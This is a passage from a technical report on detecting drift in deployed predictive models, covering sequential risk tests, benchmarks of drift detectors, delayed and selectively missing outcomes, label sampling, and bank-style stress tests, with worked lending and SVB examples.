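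As a remedy, they suggest measures that do not depend on sample size. For a category whose share changes from q to p, the effect size is |p − q|/√(q(1 − q)). They average this over all categories, weighted by q, and recommend treating a result above 0.1 as practically significant. The change from 50% to 50.5% scores 0.01. They also recommend measuring the overlap between the two distributions, which is the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each category. An overlap of 0.8 means the distributions have 80% of their mass in common.

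When the cumulative sum test raises an alarm in month 7, the current and original distributions of the input still overlap by 97%. The overlap is about 87% when the PSI reaches 0.1, and 80% when it reaches 0.25. An alarm at month 7 is therefore a reason to keep watching or to investigate, but rarely a reason to replace the model. It is useful because it leaves time before the change becomes large.

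A large change in an input doesn't always mean that actual risk has changed. If a new lender checks everybody's credit record for a marketing campaign, every applicant has one more credit enquiry on file. Monitoring the number of enquiries will show a large shift, although nobody has become more likely to default. The shift still needs attention, because the model may now treat these applicants as riskier. Drift in two inputs can also cancel out in the average prediction if one lowers customers' predicted risk and the other raises it.

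Leest and colleagues describe a model that predicts which customers will leave a website. A sudden drop in page visits by younger users triggers a drift alarm. If the cause is a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, the engineers can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger users behave, they should retrain the model. If the data pipeline is faulty, they should repair it. The test result is the same in all three cases. Engineers who receive many such alarms may stop taking them seriously, which makes a sensitive test less useful in practice than it appears.

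### Testing for harm

Another approach is to test directly whether the model's losses have grown by more than the organisation can tolerate. Because monitoring never ends, false alarms accumulate. A test run monthly with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time has a 95% chance of at least one within five years, if the months are independent. Dividing the permitted false-alarm probability among all the months keeps false alarms rare, but the test then misses more real problems, because the correction doesn't account for how similar successive results are when each one includes the earlier data.

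Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, solve this with a confidence bound that holds at all times at once. "Risk" here means the expected loss per case, such as the error rate. Their test has four steps:

1. Before deployment, estimate the model's risk on labelled data and calculate an upper bound U for it.
2. Choose a tolerance ε, such as five percentage points.
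3. After deployment, average the losses on all cases so far and calculate a lower bound L_t for the true average risk.
4. Raise an alarm when L_t exceeds U + ε.

If the true average risk never exceeds the original risk by more than ε, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, which the organisation chooses in advance. The organisation can check the result after every case without weakening this guarantee. The guarantee holds for any form of drift, as long as the losses have a known maximum and the cases are independent.

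In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits and fed them to a neural network trained on clean images. Moving the digits sideways was arguably the least disruptive change to a human eye, but it was the only one that consistently harmed the network's performance. A test for any change in the images would also have flagged the other distortions.

For slow drift, the method has a weakness similar to DDM's, because it averages the risk since deployment. With a tolerance of two points, the model whose error rate rises from 10% by 0.1 percentage points a month passes 12% in month 21, but its average since deployment passes 12% only in month 40, when the current rate is already 14%. The confidence bound adds a further delay. The method suits an organisation that wants to limit its average loss to date, but not one that wants to know whether today's decisions are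 sound.

Podkopaev and Ramdas mention that one can avoid this by starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. Good early results then cannot dilute later bad ones. The guarantee is weaker, since false alarms will eventually occur, but on average at least 1/δ steps pass before the first. With monthly steps and δ = 0.01, that is at least 100 months. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay of a related method shrinks as the harm grows. A slow drift begins with very little harm, so the delay is longest when early warning would be most useful.

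True outcomes are often expensive to collect. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a small number of true outcomes with labels from a second model. They estimate the risk from the second model's labels, then use the true outcomes to measure and remove the bias in that estimate. In their test on gradually worsening images, each step supplied one image with a true label and 15 without. The risk crossed the permitted limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm around step 760 and the original method around step 800, while a method without true labels raised none in the period studied.

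The extra labels therefore cut the delay by a fifth. Zhang and colleagues allowed a fairly high false-alarm probability of 25%, and a stricter setting would have made all the methods slower.

### How detectors perform in benchmarks

Researchers who compare detectors need to know when a drift began, which real data seldom reveal. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* gets around this by shuffling seven real datasets to remove any existing drift and then inserting an artificial one at a random point. Its 14 detectors generally did worse on gradual drift than on abrupt drift. One test gradually relabelled one class as another, which changes P(Y|X) and leaves the inputs as they were. The average results for some of the detectors were:

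| Detector | Drifts found (recall) | Alarms that were correct (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| GMA (moving average of errors) | 100% | 8% |
| DDM | 78% | 6% |
| SEED (adaptive window) | 59% | 23% |
| STEPD (recent against overall accuracy) | 54% | 23% |
| ADWIN | 27% | 5% |
| Cumulative sum | 11% | 8% |
| ABCD(X) (inputs only) | 0% | 0% |

GMA found every drift because it raised alarms almost constantly. SEED and STEPD best balanced detecting drift against avoiding false alarms, yet more than three-quarters of their alarms were false. ABCD(X) found 76% of the gradual drifts that changed the inputs, but it could not detect drifts that left the inputs unchanged.

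Differences in setup may explain why the cumulative sum did poorly in the benchmark but well in the worked example. The benchmark's classifier kept learning from every new case, so its errors could fall again before they had added up to an alarm, whereas the errors of a model that nobody updates would persist. The benchmark also monitored the error of single cases, without a known long-term baseline.

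Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, tested ten detectors on 16 datasets and also found gradual drift the hardest to detect. No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most drifts and was among the fastest, but raised more false alarms than most. DDM and the Page–Hinkley test, which is related to the cumulative sum, raised fewer false alarms but reacted more slowly.

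They also show how much the results depend on the model that a detector monitors. On one stream with gradual drift, DDM averaged 238,456 cases between false alarms when it monitored naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, and 1,408 when it monitored a decision tree. DDM had the best combined score of three detectors with naive Bayes and the worst with the decision tree. An organisation should therefore test a detector on its own model before relying on a published ranking.

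Lu and colleagues report that their uncertainty-based detector came first in 17 of 24 comparisons with classic detectors when the models kept learning, and in 15 of 24 when they learned only at the start and after an alarm. However, they measured the accuracy of a model that adapts after each alarm, not the detection delay or the number of false alarms. A detector can do well on this measure by prompting useful retraining, even if many of its alarms are false. The significance threshold also applies to each test separately, and the detector tests every dividing point, so its overall false-alarm rate is higher than the threshold. Accuracy was generally best with the strictest threshold, which may mean that many alarms at looser settings did not help.

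We can learn little from these results about drift that lasts for years. In the benchmark with 14 detectors, every gradual drift was complete within 500 to 2,500 cases, which is at most two and a half months at 1,000 cases a month. Iovine and colleagues include some streams with incremental drift, but they count an alarm as correct only if it falls within a set number of cases after the drift begins. Under that rule, if a detector correctly reported a slow drift after 32 months, its alarm could be counted as false.

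## Monitoring when outcomes arrive late or never

Tests that track a model's errors require the outcome of each case. A lender may wait one to three years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates drift in a mental-health model. When true outcomes took a year to arrive, an alarm based on them never sounded within the simulated period. Until outcomes arrive, an organisation can monitor only the model's inputs and predictions. These can reveal some kinds of drift, but not a change in P(Y|X) that leaves the inputs unchanged.

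### Why inputs and predictions are not enough

The loan-scoring model with one input, low or high debts, shows the problem:

| | Low-debt applicants | High-debt applicants | Average prediction | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before interest rates rise | 80% | 20% | 14% | 14% |
| After interest rates rise | 80% | 20% | 14% | 20% |

A monitor that uses only applications and predictions receives the same data in both rows. The predictions add no information, because a fixed model calculates them from the applications. Any statistic the monitor computes therefore has the same distribution before and after the change, no matter how much data it uses. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a normal month also has a 5% chance of an alarm in a month when the model is badly wrong.

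The limit is absolute only if the inputs stay exactly the same. A rise in interest rates would probably also change who applies for loans, and a monitor could detect that.

A monitor that reduces each case to a single score can miss changes in the inputs too. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) examines conformal test martingales, which score how typical each new case looks and accumulate evidence that the scores have changed. A large shift in the means of two variables left the distribution of the scores intact, so the test did not detect it. In *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026), Hallberg Szabadváry selected images of handwritten letters whose scores matched those of handwritten digits. The test did not detect the change when these letters replaced the digits.

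### Significant drift and stable forecasts

Watching inputs also causes false alarms. In *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022) monitored three models that forecast retail sales. Actual sales were available a week after each forecast, so they could check whether drift in the inputs or predictions gave early warning of worse forecasts.

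Every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that Eck and colleagues reported was highly significant, yet the forecast errors stayed stable. With 332,000 rows in each sample, a gap of 0.0033 between the two distributions is significant at the 5% level. On 20 March 2022, one model's predictions differed from their training distribution by 0.065, about twenty times that threshold, but Eck and colleagues judged the change to be of no practical importance.

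All the study's results come from March 2022, and it covered one of the models for only a week. Since none of the models got worse, the study could not show whether the tests would have warned of a real decline. It also has little bearing on drift that takes years.

Amazon's monitoring service uses a less sensitive test. According to *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), it checks whether the current data could have come from a distribution within a chosen distance of the reference. This prevents alarms about trivial changes, but the user has to choose the distance, and without outcomes it is hard to know how much drift the model can tolerate.

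### Measuring whether the evidence is still sufficient

Oleg Solozobov, an independent researcher, approaches the problem differently in two papers from 2026. Instead of asking whether the data have drifted, he asks whether an organisation still has enough evidence to justify relying on its model. In the paper that describes the "blind period", Solozobov calculates a sufficiency score between 0 and 1:

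S = A × (0.2C + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.2P)

- C (completeness) is the share of recent decisions with a known outcome.
- F (freshness) shrinks as the latest known outcomes age, falling to 0.55 after 30 days.
- R (reliability) is the model's F1 score.
- P (representativeness) is the similarity between current inputs and those in the reference window.

The factor A is normally 1 but shrinks if C or R falls below a minimum, so good values elsewhere cannot make up for missing outcomes or a failing model. Solozobov treats a score of 0.8 or more as sufficient and a score below 0.5 as insufficient.

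He tested this on 590,540 online transactions from a period of 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. He trained a simple model on the first 30 days, divided the rest into five windows and altered the data in three ways. Then he compared the score based on true outcomes with an estimate that used only inputs, predictions and the model's uncertainty in place of R and P:

| Change to the data | Windows in which the estimate reacted | Estimated score, last window | Score with true outcomes, last window |
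|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.294 | 0.167 |
| Noise in the inputs | 5 of 5 | 0.105 | 0.121 |
| Noise in the inputs and altered outcomes | 5 of 5 | 0.159 | 0.037 |
| Altered outcomes only | 0 of 5 | 0.294 | 0.008 |

For the last row, Solozobov relabelled more and more fraudulent transactions as legitimate, until only 0.2% still counted as fraud. The true score fell almost to zero, but the estimate was the same as for the unaltered data.

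Even the successful detections were easier than they would be in practice. Solozobov counted a reaction when the estimate for the altered data differed from the estimate for the unaltered data in the same window. A real company can't make this comparison because it has only one version of each month's data. The score also depends on weights he set by hand, and his model, with an F1 below 0.2, was too weak to reach a score of 0.8 even if every outcome had been known at once. The results are therefore more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measurement of real fraud systems.

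The other paper, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026), trained a credit model on LendingClub loans from 2008 and monitored it on loans from 2009 to 2018, about 1.37 million loans in all. Reversing the recorded outcomes of up to 25% of loans in a year did not change the readings of any of the paper's four monitors. This result was guaranteed because the monitors don't use outcomes, so it confirms that the software works as intended but adds no new evidence for the limit.

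On the unaltered loans, which are more informative, the combined alarm reached "critical" in 2011 and stayed there through 2018, while the default rate rose from 15% to 25%, with a peak of 27% in 2017. Because the alarm stayed on, it could not help a lender decide when to act. The individual measures were not clearly better. For example, the population stability index of the predictions fell from 1.03 in 2013 to 0.62 in 2015, while the default rate rose from 16% to 20%. A higher default rate does not prove that the model's error grew, since the borrowers may have been riskier in ways the model captured. Solozobov describes using a single 2008 model as a stress test, and concludes that organisations need periodic checks against true outcomes.

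### Outcomes hidden by the decision itself

Some outcomes never arrive because the decision prevents them, which researchers call the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have appeared in court. Likewise, a lender doesn't find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so testing a lending model only on approved applicants can give a misleading estimate of its accuracy for everyone who applies.

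A lender loses no money on loans it doesn't make, but it also doesn't learn whether those applicants would have repaid. If a rejected group becomes safer, the lender will keep turning away good customers without noticing. And if it later relaxes its criteria to grow, it will be lending to people it has no recent evidence about.

Lenders try to compensate for missing outcomes with "reject inference", which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as imputing those outcomes, or reweighting or extrapolating from the accepted cases. The simplest form assumes that rejected applicants would have behaved like accepted ones with the same recorded details.

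That assumption fails if loan officers know something that isn't in the data. Suppose half of all high-debt applicants have a steady job, which officers ask about but don't record. Those with steady jobs default 15% of the time, and the others default 45% of the time. If officers approve only applicants with steady jobs, the lender observes a default rate of 15% and wrongly assigns the same rate to the people it rejected. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) reports that Crook and Banasik tested reject inference in 2004 and found its assumption valid only under narrow conditions.

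De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for missing outcomes often fail even when the records include every relevant detail about each case. For instance, if a lender rejects every applicant with a certain combination of details, there are no accepted applicants with that combination to reweight.

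*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the way an organisation assigns cases to different decision-makers to help fill in missing outcomes. If applications reach strict and lenient officers more or less at random, the lenient officers' extra approvals show how some of the strict officers' rejections would have turned out. The method gives no information about applicants whom every officer rejects.

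In medicine, acting on a prediction can change the outcome, a problem that *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) also raises. Suppose a model correctly gives a group of patients a 40% risk of a complication, and treatment lowers the risk to 20%. The hospital then sees complications in 20% of them and may conclude that the model overestimates the risk. If it recalibrates the model to predict 20%, doctors may stop treating such patients, and the rate will return to 40%.

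### Early signs and estimates without outcomes

A lender can use early missed payments to estimate how many loans will default. Suppose 2% of its borrowers have historically missed a payment within three months, and 8% have eventually defaulted. If 2.6% of a new cohort miss an early payment, the lender can use the same ratio to project a default rate of 10.4%. In the loan example with a 12-month delay, a reliable indicator after three months would move the alarm from month 19 to month 10, when the error on new loans is 1.6 percentage points instead of 3.04.

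The projection assumes there are still four defaults for every early missed payment. A payment holiday for new borrowers would invalidate this assumption, because borrowers who later default would miss no early payments. Solozobov adds that cases resolved early may differ from the rest, since some frauds are much easier to discover than others.

Other records can sometimes stand in for the outcome. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a system that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with an imaging model's predictions. Mistakes in the extracted diagnoses will distort the estimate of the imaging model's accuracy, so somebody has to check those diagnoses too.

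Another approach estimates accuracy from the model's own probabilities. If a calibrated model gives a borrower a 10% chance of default, a prediction that the borrower will repay has a 90% chance of being right. Averaging these chances over all borrowers gives the expected accuracy. For the loan-scoring model, which predicts repayment for everybody at a cut-off of 50%, the results are:

| Situation | Estimated accuracy | Actual accuracy |
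|---|---|---|
| Training years | 86% | 86% |
| Half of all borrowers now have high debts | 80% | 80% |
| Default rates rise in both groups | 86% | 80% |

The estimate is right under this covariate shift but wrong under concept drift, which destroys the calibration it relies on. Covariate shift can also cause problems. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes that most calibration methods assume the distribution of inputs doesn't change. The estimate in the second row is correct only because the model's probabilities were right for each group separately.

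*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) applies the same idea to cases whose outcomes are still pending. Until the outcome arrives, a borrower with a 10% risk counts as 0.1 of a default and 0.9 of a repayment. The paper shows that the bias of this interim estimate depends on the model's calibration error. In its experiments, the method recovered the correct recall in some real settings but only partly corrected precision and the F1 score.

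*Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) estimates calibration error without new outcomes. It assumes that the outcome rate may change but that P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs among people with a given outcome, does not. In the loan example, a rise in the default rate from 14% to 20% would then raise the share of high-debt applicants from 20% to 21.6%, which a large lender could detect. Under concept drift in the example, the share stays at 20% even though defaults rise, so the method would wrongly estimate no increase. The method needs this assumption, but the lender can't verify it without the missing outcomes.

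An organisation can also run several models and watch how often they disagree. If all the models are fixed, their disagreement depends only on the inputs, so its distribution cannot change unless the inputs do. This follows from Solozobov's own mathematical argument, although he calls disagreement the most promising indicator of attacks that leave the inputs unchanged. A second model adds information about concept drift only if engineers train it on newer outcomes, which also arrive late.

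### How many true outcomes are enough

A more dependable remedy is to pay for true outcomes in a random sample of cases. A bank can ask investigators to examine some of its card payments, and a hospital can ask a second radiologist to reread some of its scans. (This doesn't work for loans, because nobody can buy the outcome of a loan that has not had time to default.)

Suppose a model's error rate was p₀ and has risen to p₁. The number of labels needed to notice the rise in one month's sample is approximately

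n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here z₁ depends on the tolerated risk of a false alarm (1.64 for 5% and 2.33 for 1%), and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of noticing the rise. For a model that used to be wrong 10% of the time, the formula gives:

| Error rate rises from 10% to | Labels a month, 5% false alarms | Labels a month, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 5,700 | 9,200 |
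| 12% | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| 15% | 250 | 400 |
| 20% | 70 | 110 |

To detect a rise half as large, the organisation needs roughly four times as many labels. The total number of decisions hardly matters. A bank with ten million payments a month needs about as many labels as one with a hundred thousand, provided it picks the payments to label at random rather than checking only the suspicious ones.

When drift is slow, combining samples from several months can reveal it sooner. Suppose the error rate starts at 10% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, and the organisation checks 250 cases a month. A single month's sample doesn't have an 80% chance of revealing the drift until month 50, when the error rate is 15%. Pooling the latest twelve months gives the same chance around month 20, when the error rate is about 12%.

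A sample of accepted cases doesn't solve the selective labels problem, so a lender has to approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. Suppose such applicants used to default 30% of the time and the lender wants to notice a fall to 25%, which would mean it is rejecting profitable loans. At the 5% setting, the formula gives about 500 loans. If each is for $1,000 and the lender loses 60 cents per dollar on a default, the 125 to 150 defaults will cost $75,000 to $90,000, less the interest it earns on all 500 loans. Random approval removes the selection bias but not the label delay, because these loans take as long as any others to produce results.

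The lender can reduce the cost by approving more of the applicants who only just miss the cut-off and very few of the riskiest. It must then weight outcomes from rarely approved groups more heavily, which makes the overall estimate less precise. Defaulting also damages the borrowers' credit records. A hospital usually has no comparable option, because it would have to withhold treatment at random from patients it believes to be in danger.

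### Linking alerts to knowledge of the system

In their survey of 94 studies, Leest and colleagues propose that organisations keep structured records of what they know about a model's surroundings, so that engineers can use them to find the cause of an alert. Their framework describes each piece of knowledge by the part of the system it concerns, the kind of information it contains and the form it is written in. For example, the fact that a user can't be active for more than 168 hours a week concerns an input variable, describes one of its normal properties and is written as a logical rule.

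They divide the surroundings into a natural system, which includes customers, competitors and holidays, and a technical system, which includes databases, data pipelines and the rules for acting on predictions. They extend their example of a website whose model predicts which customers will leave. The company offers those customers discounts, and one week the number of discounts jumps by 22%. The true outcomes take a month to arrive, so the engineers work through what they know:

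1. The model's log shows a successful retraining four days earlier, but average user activity, one of its inputs, has dropped.
2. A diagram of causes shows that age affects activity, but the ages of users have not changed.
3. The calendar shows no public holidays.
4. A competitor's campaign would mainly affect certain groups, such as young adults, but activity has fallen in every group.
5. The data pipeline leads back to a table of user sessions. A message from another team reveals that a software update now records session length in a new field and leaves the old one empty in about 35% of cases.

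The pipeline had been discarding every session with an empty field. When the engineers reran the calculation on data from before the update, activity and discounts returned to normal. Retraining the model on the faulty data would have hidden the cause.

Leest and colleagues have not yet tested the framework in practice. They plan interviews and case studies, followed by a trial with a working team. The framework requires knowledge that is often scattered across chat messages and engineers' memories. They accept that simple rules may be enough for some organisations.

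Tracking the environment can also partly overcome the limit on monitoring without outcomes. A monitor that tracks interest rates as well as applications and predictions can distinguish the two rows of the loan table, which otherwise look identical. Leest and colleagues found such external measurements in only ten of the 94 studies. An alert on interest rates can reach the lender before any borrower defaults, but it shows only that conditions have changed. To judge the damage, the lender also needs an estimate of how strongly defaults respond to rates.

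## Stress testing a model against economic and environmental scenarios

A stress test calculates losses under a specified adverse scenario, such as a three-percentage-point rise in interest rates. It can reveal an exposure before any drift begins, because it doesn't depend on warning signs in the data or the outcomes of recent decisions. Banks and their supervisors run such tests on loans and bonds. An organisation can test a predictive model the same way, but it has to work out how the model would perform in conditions that the training data hardly cover.

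### How a bank stress test runs

The Federal Reserve runs a stress test every year for large US banks, those with at least $100 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve (2024) explains that it develops the scenarios and the models, collects detailed data from the banks, and combines the three to project how each bank would do. The 2026 test shows the steps:

1. Choose a scenario. Investors suddenly lose their appetite for risk, and a severe global recession follows.
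2. Set the path of each variable. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) gives quarterly values for 28 variables up to early 2029. Unemployment rises from 4.5% to 10%, house prices fall by 30% and share prices by 58%.
3. Estimate the effect on each position. Higher unemployment, for example, means more defaults on credit cards.
4. Add up the losses. The Federal Reserve (2026) put them at almost $708 billion for the 32 banks tested.
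5. See how much capital is left. After counting the banks' income, their combined common equity tier 1 ratio fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, far above the minimum of 4.5%.

The result depends heavily on the first step. Suppose a bank has $10 of equity, $60 of loans and $40 of bonds with a duration of 6. It loses 50 cents on each dollar of loans that defaults. Leaving out its income, and counting all the bonds at market value, two scenarios turn out as follows:

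| | Recession, yields fall by 1.8 points | Mild slowdown, yields rise by 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Loans that default | 10% | 4% |
| Loss on loans | $3.0 | $1.2 |
| Change in the value of the bonds | +$4.3 | −$7.2 |
| Equity left | $11.3 | $1.6 |

The recession is much worse for the economy, yet this bank comes out of it with more equity than before. A supervisor who tested only the recession would conclude that the bank was safe.

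### The Basel interest-rate shocks

The Basel Committee has a separate test for interest rates. It covers the banking book, which is roughly everything a bank holds for the long term instead of for trading. In the version in force since January 2026, the Basel Committee sets three shock sizes for each currency, including these (in percentage points):

| Currency | All maturities (parallel) | Short rates | Long rates |
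|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Euro | 2.25 | 3.50 | 2.00 |
| Pound sterling | 2.75 | 4.25 | 2.50 |
| Yen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A bank combines these into six scenarios: all rates rise or fall together, short rates rise or fall alone, short rates fall while long rates rise, or the reverse. The short-rate shock fades with maturity, so about 42% of it remains at three and a half years. The bank then calculates its economic value of equity under each scenario. If the largest fall in that value exceeds 15% of the bank's tier 1 capital (its core capital), the supervisor must treat the bank as an outlier and review it.

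Amit Seru's simplified balance sheet for SVB, with $200 billion of assets and $15 billion of equity, would have failed this test by a wide margin. Each one-point rise in interest rates costs the bank about $7.2 billion, so a two-point rise costs $14.5 billion, or 96% of its equity. Even if deposits had a duration of 0.9 instead of Seru's 0.2, the loss would be 79% of equity.

The Basel Committee's *Recalibration of shocks in the interest rate risk in the banking book* (2024) explains how the Committee set the size of its interest rate shocks. For each currency, it took daily interest rates from 2000 to 2023 and measured how far they moved over every six-month period. It chose a value that only one change in a thousand exceeded, applied a floor and a cap, and rounded to the nearest quarter of a percentage point. The earlier method set each shock as a percentage of the currency's average rate,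 which gave tiny shocks where rates had been close to zero. For the yen, the parallel shock came to 0.53 percentage points before the Committee applied its floor of one point.

The six-month period is too short to capture slow changes. If rates rise by 0.1 points a month, they rise by only 0.6 points in any six months but by 6 points in five years.

Banks must also run reverse stress tests, which start from an unacceptable loss and look for scenarios that would cause it, rather than starting from a scenario and calculating the loss. On Seru's figures, a rise in interest rates of about 2.1 percentage points would have wiped out SVB's equity.

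### What the Federal Reserve's severe scenarios assumed

The severe scenario for 2022 contains no such rise. In the Federal Reserve's *2022 Stress Test Scenarios* (2022), the three-month Treasury rate stays near zero throughout, and the ten-year yield drops from about 1.5% to 0.75% before slowly recovering. A bank holding long-term bonds would have gained at first. The baseline scenario, which follows ordinary economic forecasts, is harder on bonds because the ten-year yield rises to about 2.5%.

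Treasury rates did rise in another part of the test, the global market shock. But the shock applied only to banks with large trading operations, and mainly to their trading positions, so it would not have covered bonds that a bank intended to keep.

The scenario was soon out of date. Its mortgage rates peaked at 3.8%, and the American Bankers Association's *2022 Stress Test Results and Emerging Headwinds* (2022) pointed out that actual financial conditions were already tighter in some respects than the scenario assumed. Steven Kelly of Yale, quoted in the CU Times' *Fed's Bank Tests Overlooked Risk of Rapid Rise in Interest Rates* (2023), said the Federal Reserve had missed an opportunity. It had announced the scenarios only weeks before it began raising rates, when the risk was already clear.

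SVB did not take the 2022 test anyway, since its first supervisory stress test was not due until 2024, according to the Federal Reserve. Under the rules in place before Congress relaxed them in 2018, it would have been tested every year from 2020. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Feldberg (2024) said the evidence was mixed on whether the relaxed rules contributed to SVB's failure.

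Taking the supervisory test in 2022 would probably not have helped SVB, because the test's severe scenario raised the value of its bonds. SVB's own test might have been more useful. The bank had to run one every year from 2014 to 2018, and the old rules would also have required it to explore scenarios specific to its business. But SVB might not have chosen to test a rise in rates. When it had trouble with its internal liquidity tests in 2022, it switched to less conservative assumptions.

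The Federal Reserve added "exploratory" scenarios to its stress test in 2024, after the bank failures. According to Finadium's *Fed stress test shows banks meet requirements but face larger capital declines*, two of the four scenarios put pressure on banks' funding by making deposits reprice rapidly, one in a milder recession and one in a more severe one. The other two tested the trading books of the largest banks. The exploratory scenarios came closer to SVB's problem, but according to the Ohio Society of CPAs' *Federal Reserve Board releases the hypothetical scenarios for its annual stress test* (2024), the results did not affect capital requirements.

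For 2026, the Federal Reserve made its methods more transparent. It asked for public comments on the proposed scenarios, published the economic model behind them and used more detailed guides for setting the variables. But in the main scenario interest rates still fall:

| Severe scenario | Three-month Treasury rate | Ten-year Treasury yield |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | stays near 0% | 1.5% to 0.75% |
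| 2025 | 4.4% to 0.1% | 4.3% to 1.0% |
| 2026 | 3.7% to 0.1% | 4.1% to 2.3% |

Falling rates are a reasonable assumption for a recession, when central banks usually cut them. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, also argues that a fall was the more sensible shock for 2024 after rates rose in 2022 and 2023. But a single scenario can cover only one direction, and a bank with long bonds needs a test of rising rates.

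### Applying the procedure to a model

A model has no balance sheet, but its owner can follow much the same steps.

1. List the background variables that barely moved in the training years. For a lender these might be interest rates, unemployment and house prices, and for a crop model rainfall and temperature. A variable belongs on the list if it varied much less in the training data than in a longer record.
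2. Set a range for each variable from that longer record. The period over which to measure changes should match the model's exposure. If a lender makes three-year loans and learns their outcomes after a year, it should look at the largest changes over four years or so, not over six months.
3. Generate data that show what the model would face within that range.
4. Run the unchanged model on these data, and measure both its error and the cost of the decisions that follow from it.
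5. Search backwards for the smallest shift that would make the model unacceptable.

In the fourth step, an organisation that relies on the model's probabilities should measure calibration as well as AUROC.

As an example of the last two steps, take the lender whose extra losses are $1.20 per $100 lent for each one-point rise in interest rates, with an acceleration (R″) of 0.40. Suppose its profit is $2.00 per $100 lent when rates are at their training level.

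| Rise in interest rates | Extra loss per $100 | Profit per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | $1.40 | $0.60 |
| 2 points | $3.20 | −$1.20 |
| 3 points | $5.40 | −$3.40 |

The profit disappears when 1.20Δz + 0.20(Δz)² = 2.00, which gives a rise of about 1.4 points. The lender therefore only has to judge whether a rise of that size is plausible during the life of its loans, rather than forecast interest rates. The Basel shock of 2 points for the dollar, based on changes within six months, suggests that it is.

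All of this assumes that the lender already knows its sensitivity to rates. To estimate that sensitivity, the lender needs the shifted data from the third step, and there are three main ways to produce them.

### Reweighting the test data

The simplest way is to count some of the existing test cases more heavily than others. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.05 in one group and 0.15 in another, and 80% of the test cases come from the first group. The overall average is

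0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07

To estimate the average loss if the groups were equally large, the analyst weights each case in the first group by 0.625 (0.5 ÷ 0.8) and each case in the second by 2.5 (0.5 ÷ 0.2). The average loss rises to 0.10. The analyst can do this with existing data and without a theory of why the mix might change.

The estimate becomes less precise as the weights grow. With 1,000 test cases, this weighted average is about as reliable as a plain average of 640 cases. If the second group had made up only 1% of the data, each of its ten cases would count 50 times, and the result would be about as reliable as a plain average of 40 cases.

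Large shifts in a continuous variable are worse for reweighting. If the variable follows a bell curve and its mean moves by δ standard deviations, reweighting divides the effective number of cases by e^(δ²). Out of 10,000 cases, a shift of two standard deviations leaves the equivalent of 183, and a shift of three leaves about one. In the earlier example of a lender with 36 months of data, interest rates had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so a rise of one point is a shift of ten standard deviations. Reweighting therefore fails for background variables that hardly moved during training.

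Reweighting inputs also leaves the relation between inputs and outcomes unchanged. If higher interest rates double the loss in the first group, the estimate from the reweighted data will still be 0.05. An analyst can account for this change by reweighting outcomes as well. For example, to raise the default rate of low-debt borrowers from 10% to 16%, the analyst counts each defaulter 1.6 times and every other borrower 0.93 times. But the 16% has to come from another source, because the test data contain no information about it.

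### Searching for the worst plausible shift

Reweighting tests one shift at a time, and the analyst may not think of the most damaging one. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, offer a way to search for it. The analyst first decides which parts of the environment could change, and describes each possible change by a number δ that is zero in the training data. The expected loss is then approximately

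L(δ) ≈ L(0) + G·δ + ½·H·δ²

This has the same form as the sensitivity formula for background variables. Thams and colleagues add a way to estimate G and H from the training distribution alone. In the simplest case, G is the covariance between the model's loss and the variable that shifts. If a medical model makes larger errors for older patients, loss and age have a positive covariance, so the model will get worse as the population ages. H is the covariance between the loss and the variable's squared distance from its average.

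The two groups above show that the approximation works well for moderate shifts but badly for extreme ones. Let δ be the change in the log-odds of belonging to the second group. Then G is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.15 − 0.05) = 0.016, and H is 0.0096. If the second group grows from 20% to 50%, δ is 1.39 and the formula gives an average loss of 0.101, close to the exact answer of 0.100. If it grows to 90%, the exact answer is 0.140, but the formula gives 0.189, which is impossible because neither group has a loss above 0.15.

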